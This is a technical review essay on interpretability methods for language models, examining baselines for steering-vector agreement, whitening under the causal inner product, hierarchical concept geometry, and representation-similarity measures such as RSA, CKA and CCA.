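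A steering vector is a mean offset that researchers add to a model's activation vectors to change its behaviour. In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) investigated why this works for some behaviours and not others, using 36 datasets of two-choice questions, each testing one behaviour. In one dataset, the model can have 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week, and picking the 10 dollars counts as short-sighted. Braun ran Llama 2-7B-Chat on 250 questions, once with each answer, and averaged the differences between the paired activations at layer 13 to get the steering vector.

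Braun measures directional agreement as the mean cosine between the individual differences and the steering vector. Higher agreement predicted larger steering effects on 500 new questions and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. In the least steerable datasets, many differences were nearly at right angles to the steering vector.

The steering vector contains every difference that Braun compares it with, so the baseline is above zero. Fournier and colleagues derive the relation for $N$ offsets of length 1 with mean pairwise cosine $c$:

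$$\text{mean cosine with their average direction}=\sqrt{\frac1N+\frac{N-1}{N}\,c}.$$

Random offsets have an agreement of 0.14 with 50 pairs and 0.06 with 250, so this baseline is a minor problem here. But agreement is roughly the square root of the mean pairwise cosine, so an agreement of 0.5 corresponds to a mean cosine of only about 0.25.

The same overlap affects Braun's test of how many questions it takes to get a stable steering vector. In most datasets, the vector computed from 150 questions had a cosine above 0.95 with the vector computed from 500, but the 500 included the 150. If the differences were pure noise, the expected cosine would still be $\sqrt{150/500} \approx 0.55$.

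The answer tokens could act like the rogue coordinate in the four-coordinate example. Braun recorded the activations at the answer itself, which is "A" or "B" in some datasets and "Yes" or "No" in others. Each difference therefore contains the behaviour part plus or minus a token part, the difference between the two answer tokens. If the matching answer is "A" half the time, the token part cancels in the steering vector but not in the individual differences. If the token part is as long as the behaviour part, agreement then can't exceed 0.71, even if the behaviour has a perfectly consistent direction. If the matching answer were always "A", agreement could be high even with no behaviour direction. Computing one mean difference for the "A" questions and another for the "B" questions would separate the two parts. Directional agreement would still help predict whether steering works, but low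 agreement would not show that the model lacks a consistent direction for the behaviour.

Braun also measured how far apart the two kinds of activations are along the steering direction, in within-class standard deviations, so the cap of 2 doesn't apply. Steering worked better when the separation was larger. Linear discriminant analysis, which finds a direction using the within-class covariance, separated the activations even in hard-to-steer datasets. This is weak evidence for a real difference, because Braun fitted the direction to the same 1,000 activations it was tested on, each with 4,096 coordinates. With so few points in so many dimensions, some direction almost always separates any two groups perfectly.

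Zeng, Subramani and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Modal Steering Vectors Exist Across Both Image and Text Generation*, computed steering vectors separately from text and from images in models that generate both. For emotion, they used 100 pairs of sentences such as "a person is happy" and "a person is sad", and 100 pairs of edited images that differ in the same way. In the middle layers of UniAR, one of their three models, the average cosine is 0.75 between text activations, 0.74 between image activations and 0.65 between text and image activations. Zeng and colleagues therefore centred the activations before comparing them. They correctly noted that centring does not change the steering vectors, which means that any dimensions with large variance can still affect them.

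Centring also determines some of the results it was meant to clarify. Zeng and colleagues scaled the activations to length 1 and subtracted the midpoint between the text mean and the image mean. The average cosine was then 0.17 within text, 0.16 within images and −0.17 between them. Subtracting the midpoint puts the two means at equal distances on opposite sides of zero, which automatically makes the positive and negative values nearly equal in size. Zeng and colleagues also found, without relying on centring, that the average happy image is 53 times as far from the average happy sentence as from the average sad image, so text and images do occupy separate regions.

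The steering vectors for the same concept can still point the same way. Zeng and colleagues compare the cosines between these vectors with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{4096}=0.016$, which assumes that the model uses all dimensions equally. The table also shows how the results would look if the effective dimension were 100. The last column gives the text vector's steering effect on images as a percentage of the image vector's.

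| Concept | Cosine | Standard deviations from zero | The same if $D=100$ | Effect on images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | 0.60 | 39 | 6.0 | 100% |
| Emotion | 0.47 | 30 | 4.7 | 105% |
| Age | 0.31 | 20 | 3.1 | 129% |
| Cleanness | 0.20 | 13 | 2.0 | 94% |
| Chaos | 0.14 | 9 | 1.4 | 77% |
| Depth | 0.03 | 2 | 0.3 | 85% |
| Size | −0.02 | −1 | −0.2 | 73% |
| Left or right | −0.02 | −2 | −0.2 | 7% |

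The alignment for colour, emotion and age would probably still exceed chance under a wider baseline. Three of the eight cosines are within 0.03 of zero, which would be unlikely if chance cosines had a standard deviation of 0.3, so the relevant effective dimension is probably well above 10. The alignment for cleanness and chaos is less certain, as are several cosines of 0.07 to 0.09 in the other two models, which Zeng and colleagues count as four to six standard deviations. Mismatched concepts, such as emotion in text and size in images, would provide a direct baseline. The eight text vectors and eight image vectors form 56 such pairs, although some of these concepts may be related.

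In UniAR, each steering vector computed from one half of the pairs had a cosine of at least 0.91 with its counterpart from the other half. The halves don't overlap, so the baseline for this cosine is zero on average. The vectors are therefore stable, but a rogue dimension that changes consistently with the wording or the image editing would be stable too.

The steering experiments are stronger evidence of shared directions than the cosines, because they measure an effect on the output. The text vectors for depth and size steer images well, although they are almost at right angles to the image vectors. The correlation between cosine and successful transfer from text to images was 0.76 in UniAR, but −0.27 and −0.12 in the other two models. Each correlation uses only seven concepts, counted at three depths in the network. Two vectors can share a small component that strongly affects later layers,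 while larger, less relevant coordinates keep their cosine near zero. If that explains the results for depth and size, standardizing with the within-class variances should raise their cosines. If the cosines stay near zero, the model may have several separate directions that produce the same change in an image.

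## Whitening and the claim that unrelated concepts are orthogonal

A cosine near zero between two concept directions may mean that the concepts are independent, or just that almost any two directions in the space are nearly orthogonal. After whitening, the second is true of any high-dimensional space. Yet the best-known argument for whitening concept directions is that it makes independent concepts orthogonal. Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, define an inner product with this property and derive a formula for it.

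### The causal inner product

The argument concerns only a language model's final vector $h$ and its unembedding vectors $w_t$, whose dot products $h\cdot w_t$ are the token scores. Park and colleagues treat a concept as something that can change while everything else stays the same, such as the language of a word or the gender of the person it refers to. They define each concept by word pairs, such as "king" and "queen" for gender. Two concepts are causally separable if every combination of their values exists. Language and gender are separable because English has "king" and "queen" and French has "roi" and "reine". Switching from English to French is not separable from switching from English to Russian, because a word can't end up in both French and Russian.

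1. A concept $W$ has a measuring direction $g_W$ if the offsets of all its pairs, such as queen − king and woman − man, are positive multiples of $g_W$. If the next token must be "king" or "queen", the log odds of "queen" are then a positive multiple of $h\cdot g_W$.
2. The concept has a steering direction $s_W$ if adding $s_W$ to $h$ makes the second word of each pair more likely and leaves every separable concept $Z$ alone. This requires $s_W\cdot g_W>0$ and $s_W\cdot g_Z=0$.
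3. Training doesn't fix the angles between measuring directions. For any invertible matrix $A$ and any vector $b$, one can replace every $w_t$ by $Aw_t+b$ and every $h$ by $(A^{\top})^{-1}h$. For a given text, all scores then change by the same amount, so the predictions stay the same, but the angles change.
4. Choosing an inner product $g^{\top}Mg'$ therefore takes some further principle. Park and colleagues require $g_W^{\top}Mg_Z=0$ for all separable concepts, and call the result a causal inner product. The vector $Mg_W$ then meets both conditions in step 2, so it is the steering direction, provided that there are enough separable concepts to leave only one candidate.
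5. A random French word is hardly more likely to refer to a man than a random English one. Park and colleagues therefore assume that $s_W\cdot w$ and $s_Z\cdot w$ are uncorrelated over the vocabulary, so $s_W^{\top}\Sigma s_Z=0$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the unembedding vectors.

If a model has as many mutually separable concepts as dimensions, with linearly independent directions, steps 4 and 5 imply that $\Sigma^{-1}$ makes these directions orthogonal. Park and colleagues therefore choose $M=\Sigma^{-1}$:

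$$\langle u,v\rangle_C=u^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}v=(\Sigma^{-1/2}u)\cdot(\Sigma^{-1/2}v).$$

This is the ordinary dot product after ZCA whitening, so a cosine under the causal inner product is a whitened cosine.

Step 4 is a definition, so it can't be evidence that models represent separable concepts orthogonally. Step 5 is a claim about words, and it doesn't hold for every pair of concepts. For example, German capitalizes all nouns, so a random German word is more likely to have a capital letter than a random French one. The derivation also requires 4,096 mutually separable concepts for a model with 4,096 dimensions, and nobody has listed that many.

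The formula solves the problem in step 3. If every $w_t$ becomes $Aw_t+b$, the covariance becomes $A\Sigma A^{\top}$, and $A$ cancels in the inner product. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis that concepts are directions as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. Park and colleagues treat all tables related by some $A$ and $b$ as the same, and whitened cosines are equal across these tables. Cosines based on a covariance that weights words by their frequency, as Yokoi and colleagues propose, are also equal across them, but their values would generally differ from those the formula gives.

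### The test on LLaMA-2

Park and colleagues computed directions for 27 concepts in LLaMA-2-7B, which has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and 4,096 dimensions. Ten of the concepts are changes of verb form, such as accept to accepted. Four are pairs of languages, and others include gender, plurals and capital letters. Each direction is the average offset across 4 to 63 word pairs. Every word had to be a single token, which excludes "princess". Some words are also ambiguous, such as king and queen, which can be playing cards. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Nguyen and Leng, 2025) proposes a method based on activation differences that does not depend on single-token pairs.

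For 26 of the 27 concepts, the offset of a word pair aligned much better with the average offset of the concept's other pairs than the offsets of 100,000 random pairs did. The exception was the thing-and-part concept, which includes pairs such as bus and seats. Whitening alone can't produce this result, because it treats true and random pairs alike.

The whitened cosines between different concepts were mostly close to zero. The exceptions formed blocks, mainly among the verb forms and among the languages, which Park and colleagues explain by similar meaning. Shared words could account for much of this. The pairs (accept, accepts) and (accept, accepted) start from the same word, which by itself gives a cosine of about 0.5. English–French and French–German share the French words with opposite signs, which gives about −0.5 if the averages of the three languages are unrelated. (The published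 plot shows absolute values.)

Park and colleagues also plotted ordinary cosines and were surprised that most separable concepts in LLaMA-2 were nearly orthogonal even without whitening. *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* offers an explanation by deriving that gradient descent can make independent concepts almost orthogonal under the ordinary dot product. The clearest exception was the direction from frequent to infrequent words, which had high ordinary cosines with many separable concepts and much lower cosines after whitening. In Gemma-2B, the ordinary cosines didn't reflect the concepts' meanings, but the whitened ones did.

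Two further tests look independent but largely repeat the first. In one, Park and colleagues checked that $s_W\cdot w$ and $s_Z\cdot w$ are uncorrelated over the vocabulary for separable concepts, with $s_W=\Sigma^{-1}g_W$. The covariance of these two quantities is

$$s_W^{\top}\Sigma s_Z=g_W^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\Sigma\,\Sigma^{-1}g_Z=g_W^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}g_Z,$$

which is the inner product they had already plotted. In the other test, they added $\alpha s_W$ to the final vector for texts such as "Long live the". With the gender direction, "queen" became more likely relative to "king", but "King" did not. The change in the log odds of "King" against "king" is

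$$\alpha\,g_W^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}(w_{\text{King}}-w_{\text{king}}),$$

which doesn't depend on the text or on any layer of the model. It is again a whitened dot product between two concepts, this time with a single word pair for one of them.

The best evidence that the directions matter in the model comes from a test that doesn't use whitening. The dot product of the French–Spanish direction with the final vector separated French from Spanish Wikipedia texts, and the gender direction did not. The directions came from word pairs and the test used running text, so the way the directions were constructed did not guarantee this result.

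### Random categories and untrained tables

*The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to categories such as animal, mammal and bird. It computes a concept's vector from the whitened unembedding vectors of its words. The theory predicts that the difference between the vectors for "bird" and "animal" is orthogonal to the vector for "animal", because a change in the kind of animal should not change the probability that the word refers to an animal. It also predicts that the vectors of sibling categories form a simplex, the generalization of a triangle to more dimensions. Both predictions seemed to hold when tested on Gemma with 957 concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges nouns from general to specific.

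Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues object in *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, a blog post for the ICLR 2025 conference, that the same geometry appears almost everywhere. They ran the original code on three kinds of input where it should mean nothing:

- Emotion words, grouped under joy, sadness, anger and so on. The joy words were spread around zero along the sadness direction, although Golechha and colleagues expected negative values for opposites.
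- Five nonsense categories of about 100 unrelated words each. One included "toaster", "penguin" and "submarine". They also gave orthogonal steps and simplices.
- A random, untrained unembedding table, with the real animal categories. The result was again the same.

The emotion words are the weakest of the three. Opposites occur in similar contexts, so their vectors are often similar, and it isn't clear that joy words should have negative values on a sadness direction. The other two are hard to answer, because neither a random category nor an untrained table contains any meaning. The simplex result is close to automatic, since any three points that don't lie on one line form a triangle, and a few points in 2,048 dimensions practically always form a simplex.

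### Why whitening makes unrelated words orthogonal

With at least as many dimensions as tokens, whitening makes the orthogonality exact. Let the rows of the matrix $X$ be the centred unembedding vectors of $n$ tokens, and suppose the original vectors are linearly independent. The covariance is $\Sigma=X^{\top}X/n$. It has no inverse here, so whitening must use the pseudoinverse $\Sigma^{+}$, which inverts only the directions that have variance. The dot products of all pairs of whitened tokens are then the entries of

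$$X\Sigma^{+}X^{\top}=n\,X(X^{\top}X)^{+}X^{\top}=n\Big(I-\tfrac1n\mathbf 1\mathbf 1^{\top}\Big).$$

The second step holds because $X(X^{\top}X)^{+}X^{\top}$ is the projection onto the column space of $X$. After centring, the entries of each column sum to zero, and $n-1$ of the columns are linearly independent, so the column space contains every vector whose entries sum to zero.

Every whitened token therefore has squared length $n-1$, and any two have a dot product of −1, as with the small sets of texts in Wadia and colleagues. For four different tokens $a$, $b$, $c$ and $e$,

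$$(x_a-x_b)\cdot(x_c-x_e)=-1+1+1-1=0.$$

After whitening, the offset from "king" to "queen" is exactly orthogonal to the offset from "toaster" to "penguin", and to every other offset that shares no word with it. This result does not depend on the original vectors, so it holds even if they were never trained.

Real models have more tokens than dimensions, so the orthogonality is only approximate. Whitening makes all variances equal, which raises the effective dimension to its maximum, the number of coordinates, so no other linear map makes random offsets more nearly orthogonal on average. After whitening, the cosines between random offsets have a standard deviation of 0.016 in LLaMA-2-7B and 0.022 in Gemma-2B, which has 2,048 dimensions.

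A whitened cosine of 0.02 between gender and language is therefore what two invented concepts would give. It is consistent with the theory of Park and colleagues, but we would also expect it if the concepts were unrelated in some other way, or if one of them weren't a concept at all.

### The reply and the random-parent control

In a reply on the forum LessWrong, Park agreed that the original experiments lacked baselines and pointed to a new version of the paper on hierarchies. The new version includes a control that assigns each concept a random parent. In this control, the vector from the parent to the concept is not orthogonal to the parent. Park concluded that high dimension alone does not explain the orthogonality found with true parents.

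This control doesn't answer the objection, because meaningless categories would pass it too. Suppose all whitened word vectors have length 1 and are exactly orthogonal, and a category's vector is the average of its words. (The actual method weights the words differently.) Let a parent have $s$ words, of which $t$ belong to the child. The average $p$ of the parent then has squared length $1/s$, and its dot product with the average $c$ of the child is also $1/s$, so

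$$(c-p)\cdot p=\tfrac1s-\tfrac1s=0$$

for any nested categories whatever. If the child shares no words with the parent, $c\cdot p=0$, and the cosine between $c-p$ and $p$ is $-1/\sqrt{1+s/t}$.

Park and colleagues estimated each vector from an independently chosen 70% of the category's words, so the words used for a parent don't include all the words used for its child. In the example with orthogonal words, this changes the cosine for true parents to $-0.3/\sqrt{s/t-0.4}$.

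| Parent's words per word of the child | True parent | Unrelated parent |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.24 | −0.58 |
| 5 | −0.14 | −0.41 |
| 20 | −0.07 | −0.22 |

True parents come out closer to zero than unrelated ones, even though the words have no structure. The control detects that the child's words are among the parent's words, which is also true of nonsense categories. A second control in the new version shuffles the unembedding vectors among the tokens. This control is more relevant because it keeps the nesting but removes the meaning. A claim about meaning has to rest on a difference between the real and shuffled vectors.

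A real category could differ from a random set of words in the length of its average vector. The average of 100 unrelated whitened word vectors is about a tenth as long as a single vector, because the vectors mostly cancel. If bird words share a direction, the average of 100 of them will be longer. This test can fail if the words don't share a direction, while the orthogonality test is almost guaranteed to pass.

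Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, repeated the parent test on Gemma-2B and found the same pattern, near zero for true parents and displaced for shuffled ones. They found it again in artificial vectors built only from the rule that words closer together in WordNet co-occur more often, and concluded that the pattern need not reflect a special mechanism for hierarchies. The calculation above implies that the pattern can appear even without the co-occurrence rule.

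Nava and Wyart's own prediction is easier to refute. If co-occurrence between words falls with their distance in WordNet, the strongest principal components of the vectors for a set of organisms should separate plants from animals, and later ones should separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. Across many small trees of words, the word2vec and Gemma vectors matched the predicted components much better than the same vectors did with shuffled labels. Nava and Wyart report similar conclusions with and without whitening, so whitening can't be the source of the match.

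### A covariance with the right spectrum and random directions

Golechha and colleagues replaced the words or the table and kept the whitening. Acharya, Rimal and Dhakal (2026), in *Concepts Whisper While Syntax Shouts*, did the reverse and replaced the directions in the covariance. They wanted to transfer a concept direction from one language to another inside the same model. The usual method finds the rotation $Q$ that brings the vectors of one language as close as possible to those of the other. Their version whitens first and undoes the whitening afterwards:

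$$v_{\text{new}}=\Sigma_2^{1/2}\,Q^{\top}\,\Sigma_1^{-1/2}\,v,$$

where $\Sigma_1$ and $\Sigma_2$ come from the unembedding vectors of the two languages. They scored each method by the cosine between the transferred direction and the one they computed directly in the target language.

If the causal inner product captures something about meaning, its principal directions should matter. To test this, Acharya and colleagues wrote each covariance as $U\Lambda U^{\top}$, kept the variances in $\Lambda$ and replaced $U$ with a random rotation. In this matched-spectrum randomization, the randomized covariance stretches and shrinks space by the same factors as the real one, but along arbitrary directions. They used 17 models, four language pairs and five random rotations.

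| Covariance | Better than rotation alone | Average gain in cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Real | 50.3% | 0.0009 |
| Random directions | 51.0% | 0.0010 |

The difference between the two versions has a $p$-value of 0.95, and each beats plain rotation about half the time. Acharya and colleagues conclude that any benefit of whitening comes from damping the dominant directions, whatever those directions contain, but the table shows practically no benefit to explain. The experiment is evidence against using whitening for this task, and weaker evidence about why whitening helps where it does.

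Another possible reason for the tie is that Acharya and colleagues added a ridge of 0.1 to every variance. If unembedding vectors have length 1 and 4,096 coordinates, the average variance per coordinate is about 0.0002, roughly 400 times smaller than the ridge. Whitening with either covariance would then leave the relative weights of most directions nearly unchanged.

The other reason is that the formula may use the inverse of the correct transformation. In the theory of Park and colleagues, if an unembedding vector $w$ becomes $\Sigma^{-1/2}w$, then a final vector $h$ must become $\Sigma^{1/2}h$ to keep the score $h\cdot w$ unchanged. Elsewhere in their paper, Acharya and colleagues compute concept directions from the model's internal states. If they used those directions here, then according to the theory they should have multiplied by $\Sigma^{1/2}$, which strengthens the dominant directions,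 instead of $\Sigma^{-1/2}$, which weakens them.

### Concepts in low-variance directions

Acharya and colleagues then measured where concept directions lie relative to the principal directions of the unembedding covariance. For each of Park and colleagues' 27 concepts, they averaged the differences between the final-layer states of paired words. They then added up principal directions, from the largest variance to the smallest, until these accounted for half of the concept vector's squared length, and recorded the share of the total variance those directions held. A vector with no preferred direction would need half of the directions, which hold 76% of the variance in the average model. The directions needed for the concepts held 93% on average.

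| Model | Concepts | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 100% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.6% | 79% |
| Gemma-2-2b | 96% | 80% |
| Mistral-7B | 91% | 79% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 77% | 77% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 74% | 75% |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 62% | 74% |

So in 14 of the 17 models, concept directions lie mainly where the unembedding vectors vary little. Acharya and colleagues count the other three as fitting this pattern too, because their second measure is negative in every model. This measure is the signed area between the curve of cumulative squared length and the curve a vector would have if its squared length were distributed like the variance. But zero is the wrong baseline, because random vectors also have negative values, between −0.16 and −0.21 in the nine Qwen models.

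Subtraction alone could produce the pattern. If the states of any two words share large components along the dominant directions, subtracting one state from the other removes those components, whether or not the words are related to a concept. The covariance adds to this effect because Acharya and colleagues did not centre it, so the common mean of the unembedding vectors counts as variance. A direction that subtraction removes may then appear as one of those with the most variance.

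They checked for this artefact with two methods that don't subtract one state from another. One is a linear probe, a classifier whose weights give a direction. The other is a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to rebuild the model's states from a few active features at a time, each with its own direction. Both gave clearly negative values with tiny $p$-values, and Acharya and colleagues consider the artefact ruled out. A comparison with random vectors is less clear:

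| Model | Differences | Check | Random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | −0.272 | −0.185 (probe) | −0.175 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.159 | −0.167 (probe) | about −0.20 |
| Gemma-2-2b | −0.389 | −0.240 (autoencoder) | about −0.21 |

(The last two random values are estimates from Qwen models whose variance is about as concentrated.) Without subtraction, almost all of the excess over random vectors disappears in Qwen2.5-3B, and most of it disappears in Gemma-2-2b. The probes are a conservative check, since their training favours directions with large variance. Acharya and colleagues also plot nearly all the probe curves below the random range, which is hard to reconcile with these numbers. Still, subtraction could explain much of the effect in the differences. Differences between randomly paired words would be the right baseline.

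Acharya and colleagues used that baseline for the unembedding vectors and found the opposite pattern. In four models, offsets between paired words lean toward the high-variance directions, with values from 0.05 to 0.10, while random offsets have values from −0.07 to −0.12. They suggest that the model rotates concepts from one set of directions to the other as it processes a text.

The causal inner product predicts a contrast of this kind without any rotation. If $s_W=\Sigma^{-1}g_W$, the steering direction equals the measuring direction with each principal component divided by its variance. For example, if two principal directions have variances of 10 and 1, a measuring direction of $(3,1)$ gives a steering direction of $(0.3,1)$, and the share of squared length in the first principal direction falls from 90% to 8%. The result therefore fits the causal geometry quite well, although Acharya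 and colleagues present it as a surprise after that geometry's failure. Comparing $\Sigma^{-1}g_W$ directly with the differences between states would be a sharper test.

They explain the pattern by proposing that grammar occupies the high-variance directions, so concepts can change elsewhere without disturbing it. In six of eight models, a classifier identified parts of speech better from the top tenth of the directions than from the bottom tenth, by 2 to 5 percentage points. In the other two, both Qwen2.5 models, it did worse. Adding the top part of a concept vector to the states also raised perplexity more than adding the bottom part (4.8% against 1.8% in one Gemma test), but not in Qwen2.5-3B or Mistral-7B. Changes along high-variance directions alter the differences between token scores more by definition, so grammar isn't needed to explain this asymmetry. Also, 16 of the 27 concepts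 are grammatical, such as verb endings and plurals, and the verb forms lay outside the high-variance directions about as much as the semantic concepts did.

### Whitening in a factorization score

Whitening can also make a claim harder to support. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, studied whether image models represent a picture as a sum of parts, one for each attribute. For a small red square, for example, the vector would be the sum of one vector for small, one for red and one for square. They estimated each part by averaging the centred embeddings of all images with that attribute value, then measured how well the sums reproduce the embeddings:

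$$R^2=1-\frac{\text{total squared error of the sums}}{\text{total squared distance from the mean}}.$$

Without whitening, the $R^2$ score is an average of the principal components' separate $R^2$ values, weighted by their variances. Suppose the sums perfectly reproduce one component with variance 100 and completely miss nine others with variance 1 each. The score is then $100/109=0.92$. Whitening gives every component the same weight, so the dominant component no longer inflates the score, which drops to 0.10. Whitening can also raise the score. If the sums missed only the dominant component, the score would rise from 0.08 to 0.90.

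Weighting all directions equally would also be a problem if thousands of them held only noise. Uselis and colleagues avoided this by first projecting the embeddings onto the directions that linear classifiers use to recognize the attributes. Causal whitening has no such step and gives every direction in the unembedding table the same weight.

The whitened scores were between 0.4 and 0.6, compared with 0.12 to 0.42 for a random baseline, depending on the dataset. Sums of parts therefore account for a moderate share of the structure. Models with higher scores were also better at recognizing attributes in combinations that their classifiers hadn't seen in training. This link to performance gives the score some meaning that doesn't depend on the choice of inner product.

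Uselis and colleagues also compared directions for different attributes. Their average cosine was 0.09 to 0.12 in trained models and 0.32 in a randomly initialized one, so the untrained model doesn't reproduce the result, unlike the untrained table of Golechha and colleagues. But a higher effective dimension in the trained models would lower all cosines, including those between directions unrelated to the attributes. If the figures are averages of absolute values, random directions would match them with an effective dimension of about 6 in the untrained model and about 60 in the trained ones. Measuring cosines between random offsets in each model would show whether the drop is specific to attribute directions.

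### Claims that become easier or harder

Whitening makes orthogonality easier to find, and small samples make it easier still. Suppose the true directions of two concepts have a whitened cosine of 0.5 and a squared length of 100. In 4,096 dimensions, the offset of two unrelated words has a squared length of about 8,192, so averaging 20 pairs leaves noise with a squared length of up to 410. The expected cosine between the estimated directions is then

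$$\frac{0.5\cdot100}{100+410}=0.10.$$

With nine pairs, the number that Park and colleagues had for superlatives, it is 0.05. Real pairs share some content, which reduces the noise, but a researcher could still mistake two closely related concepts for nearly independent ones. Computing each concept's direction separately from two halves of its pairs would reveal the problem. If those two directions have a cosine of only 0.1 with each other, a cosine of 0.1 with another concept's direction isn't low.

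For the same reason, similarity is harder to find after whitening and more convincing when it appears. In a whitened space with 4,096 dimensions, a cosine of 0.1 is six standard deviations from zero. The agreement among held-out word pairs in LLaMA-2 is one such result.

When raw and whitened cosines disagree, which measure to use depends on the question. In LLaMA-2, the frequency direction had high raw cosines with many other concepts but low whitened ones. The whitened cosines are the better guide to whether those concepts differ in meaning from frequency. But the ordinary dot product shows whether moving a final vector along one direction also changes its projection on another, as in the first section's example of gender and number. Whitening can hide a real overlap of this kind.

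## Comparing whole representations with RSA and CKA

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA) compare how two models arrange the same set of inputs, rather than testing concepts one at a time. Both use the similarities among inputs within each model and compare them between the models. A single direction with large variance can determine the score in both measures.

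### RSA and CKA on four words

Suppose two models represent four words with two coordinates each:

| Word | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat | (3, 1) | (3, 1) |
| dog | (3, −1) | (3, −1) |
| car | (−3, 1) | (−3, −1) |
| bus | (−3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

The first coordinate separates animals from vehicles in both models. The second coordinates of the two models are uncorrelated.

RSA, which comes from neuroscience, has two steps. The first is to compute the distance between every pair of inputs in each model, here the squared Euclidean distance:

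| Pair | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| cat, dog | 4 | 4 |
| cat, car | 36 | 40 |
| cat, bus | 40 | 36 |
| dog, car | 40 | 36 |
| dog, bus | 36 | 40 |
| car, bus | 4 | 4 |

The second step is to correlate the two columns. The Pearson correlation is 0.98, although the models agree on only one of their two coordinates. The Spearman (rank) correlation is lower, at 0.5, because the first coordinate takes only two values, so the second determines the order of many pairs. If the first coordinate took many different values, it would determine most of the ranks. Without the first coordinate, both correlations are −0.5.

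A shared mean affects cosine distance but not Euclidean distance. *The Representational Alignment between Humans and Language Models* (2025) uses cosine distance. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses correlation distance, which is 1 minus the Pearson correlation between the coordinates of two vectors. Like layer normalization, correlation distance doesn't remove the shared mean.

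Linear CKA has three steps:

1. Centre the vectors in each model. In the example, the means are already zero.
2. Compute the dot product of every pair of inputs, including each input with itself. For "cat", this gives 10, 8, −8 and −10 in model 1 and 10, 8, −10 and −8 in model 2.
3. Treat the two tables of dot products, $K$ and $L$, as two long vectors and take their cosine:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}=\frac{1296}{1312}=0.99.$$

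Without the first coordinate, CKA is 0.

### Weighting by variance

Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed CKA for comparing neural networks and also wrote it in a form that shows how much each direction counts. Let $\lambda_i$ and $u_i$ be the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of $K$, and $\lambda'_j$ and $u'_j$ those of $L$. Each eigenvalue is the variance along one principal component, multiplied by the number of inputs. Its eigenvector lists where the inputs lie along that component, rescaled to length 1. Then

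$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\sum_i\sum_j\lambda_i\lambda'_j\,(u_i\cdot u'_j)^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j\lambda_j'^2}}.$$

A match between two directions counts by the product of their eigenvalues. Suppose each of two spaces has one direction with variance 100 and 99 directions with variance 1, and they share only the first. CKA is then

$$\frac{100\cdot100}{100^2+99\cdot1^2}=\frac{10{,}000}{10{,}099}=0.99.$$

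The shared direction has about half of the total variance (100 of 199), but it determines almost the entire score because CKA squares the variances. If the spaces shared the other 99 directions but not the first, CKA would be $99/10{,}099=0.01$.

A dominant direction can also hide a real similarity. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows mathematically that adding strong noise to one of two otherwise identical representations lowers CKA to about $\sqrt{k/P}$ or less, where $k$ is the number of signal dimensions and $P$ the number of inputs. With 10 dimensions and 1,000 inputs, this limit is about 0.1. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that two networks can compute the same function and still have a CKA near zero. Duplicating one neuron many times is enough to cause this, because 100 copies affect the dot products as much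 as multiplying the neuron's variance by 100.

Kornblith and colleagues argue that a similarity measure should give more weight to directions with large variance. They found that image networks trained from different random starting points develop similar large principal components, and they point out that gradient descent learns fastest along such components. This is a good reason if the large components contain what the network has learned about its inputs, but in language models the largest coordinates often respond to full stops or to the first position in a text.

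### Canonical correlation analysis

Canonical correlation analysis (CCA) ignores variance. It finds the direction in each representation along which the inputs' values correlate most strongly, then repeats this with directions uncorrelated with the earlier ones. For two representations with $p$ coordinates each, the average squared correlation is

$$R^2_{\text{CCA}}=\frac1p\sum_i\sum_j(u_i\cdot u'_j)^2.$$

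This is the CKA formula with all eigenvalues equal, so CCA gives the same result as whitening both representations and then computing CKA. In the example with 100 directions, the result is 0.01 because the spaces share only one of them.

However, CCA requires many more inputs than coordinates. If both representations have at least $n-1$ independent coordinates for $n$ inputs, whitening makes every pair of inputs equally similar, so every canonical correlation is 1 even for unrelated models. Kornblith and colleagues prove more generally that any measure that doesn't change under invertible linear maps gives the same score to all representations with at least as many independent coordinates as inputs. Even with more inputs, the baseline for unrelated representations is high. If each has $p$ coordinates, $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$ averages $p/(n-1)$, which is 0.41 for 4,096 coordinates and 10,000 inputs.

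To compare the measures, Kornblith and colleagues trained ten image networks with the same design from different initial weights. For each layer of one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another, which should be the one at the same position. With CKA, it was 99.3% of the time. With $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$, it was only 10.6% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing among nine layers. But in transformers, all the measures did much better than guessing, and $R^2_{\text{CCA}}$ did slightly better than linear CKA. CKA's advantage in image networks may therefore not carry over to language models.

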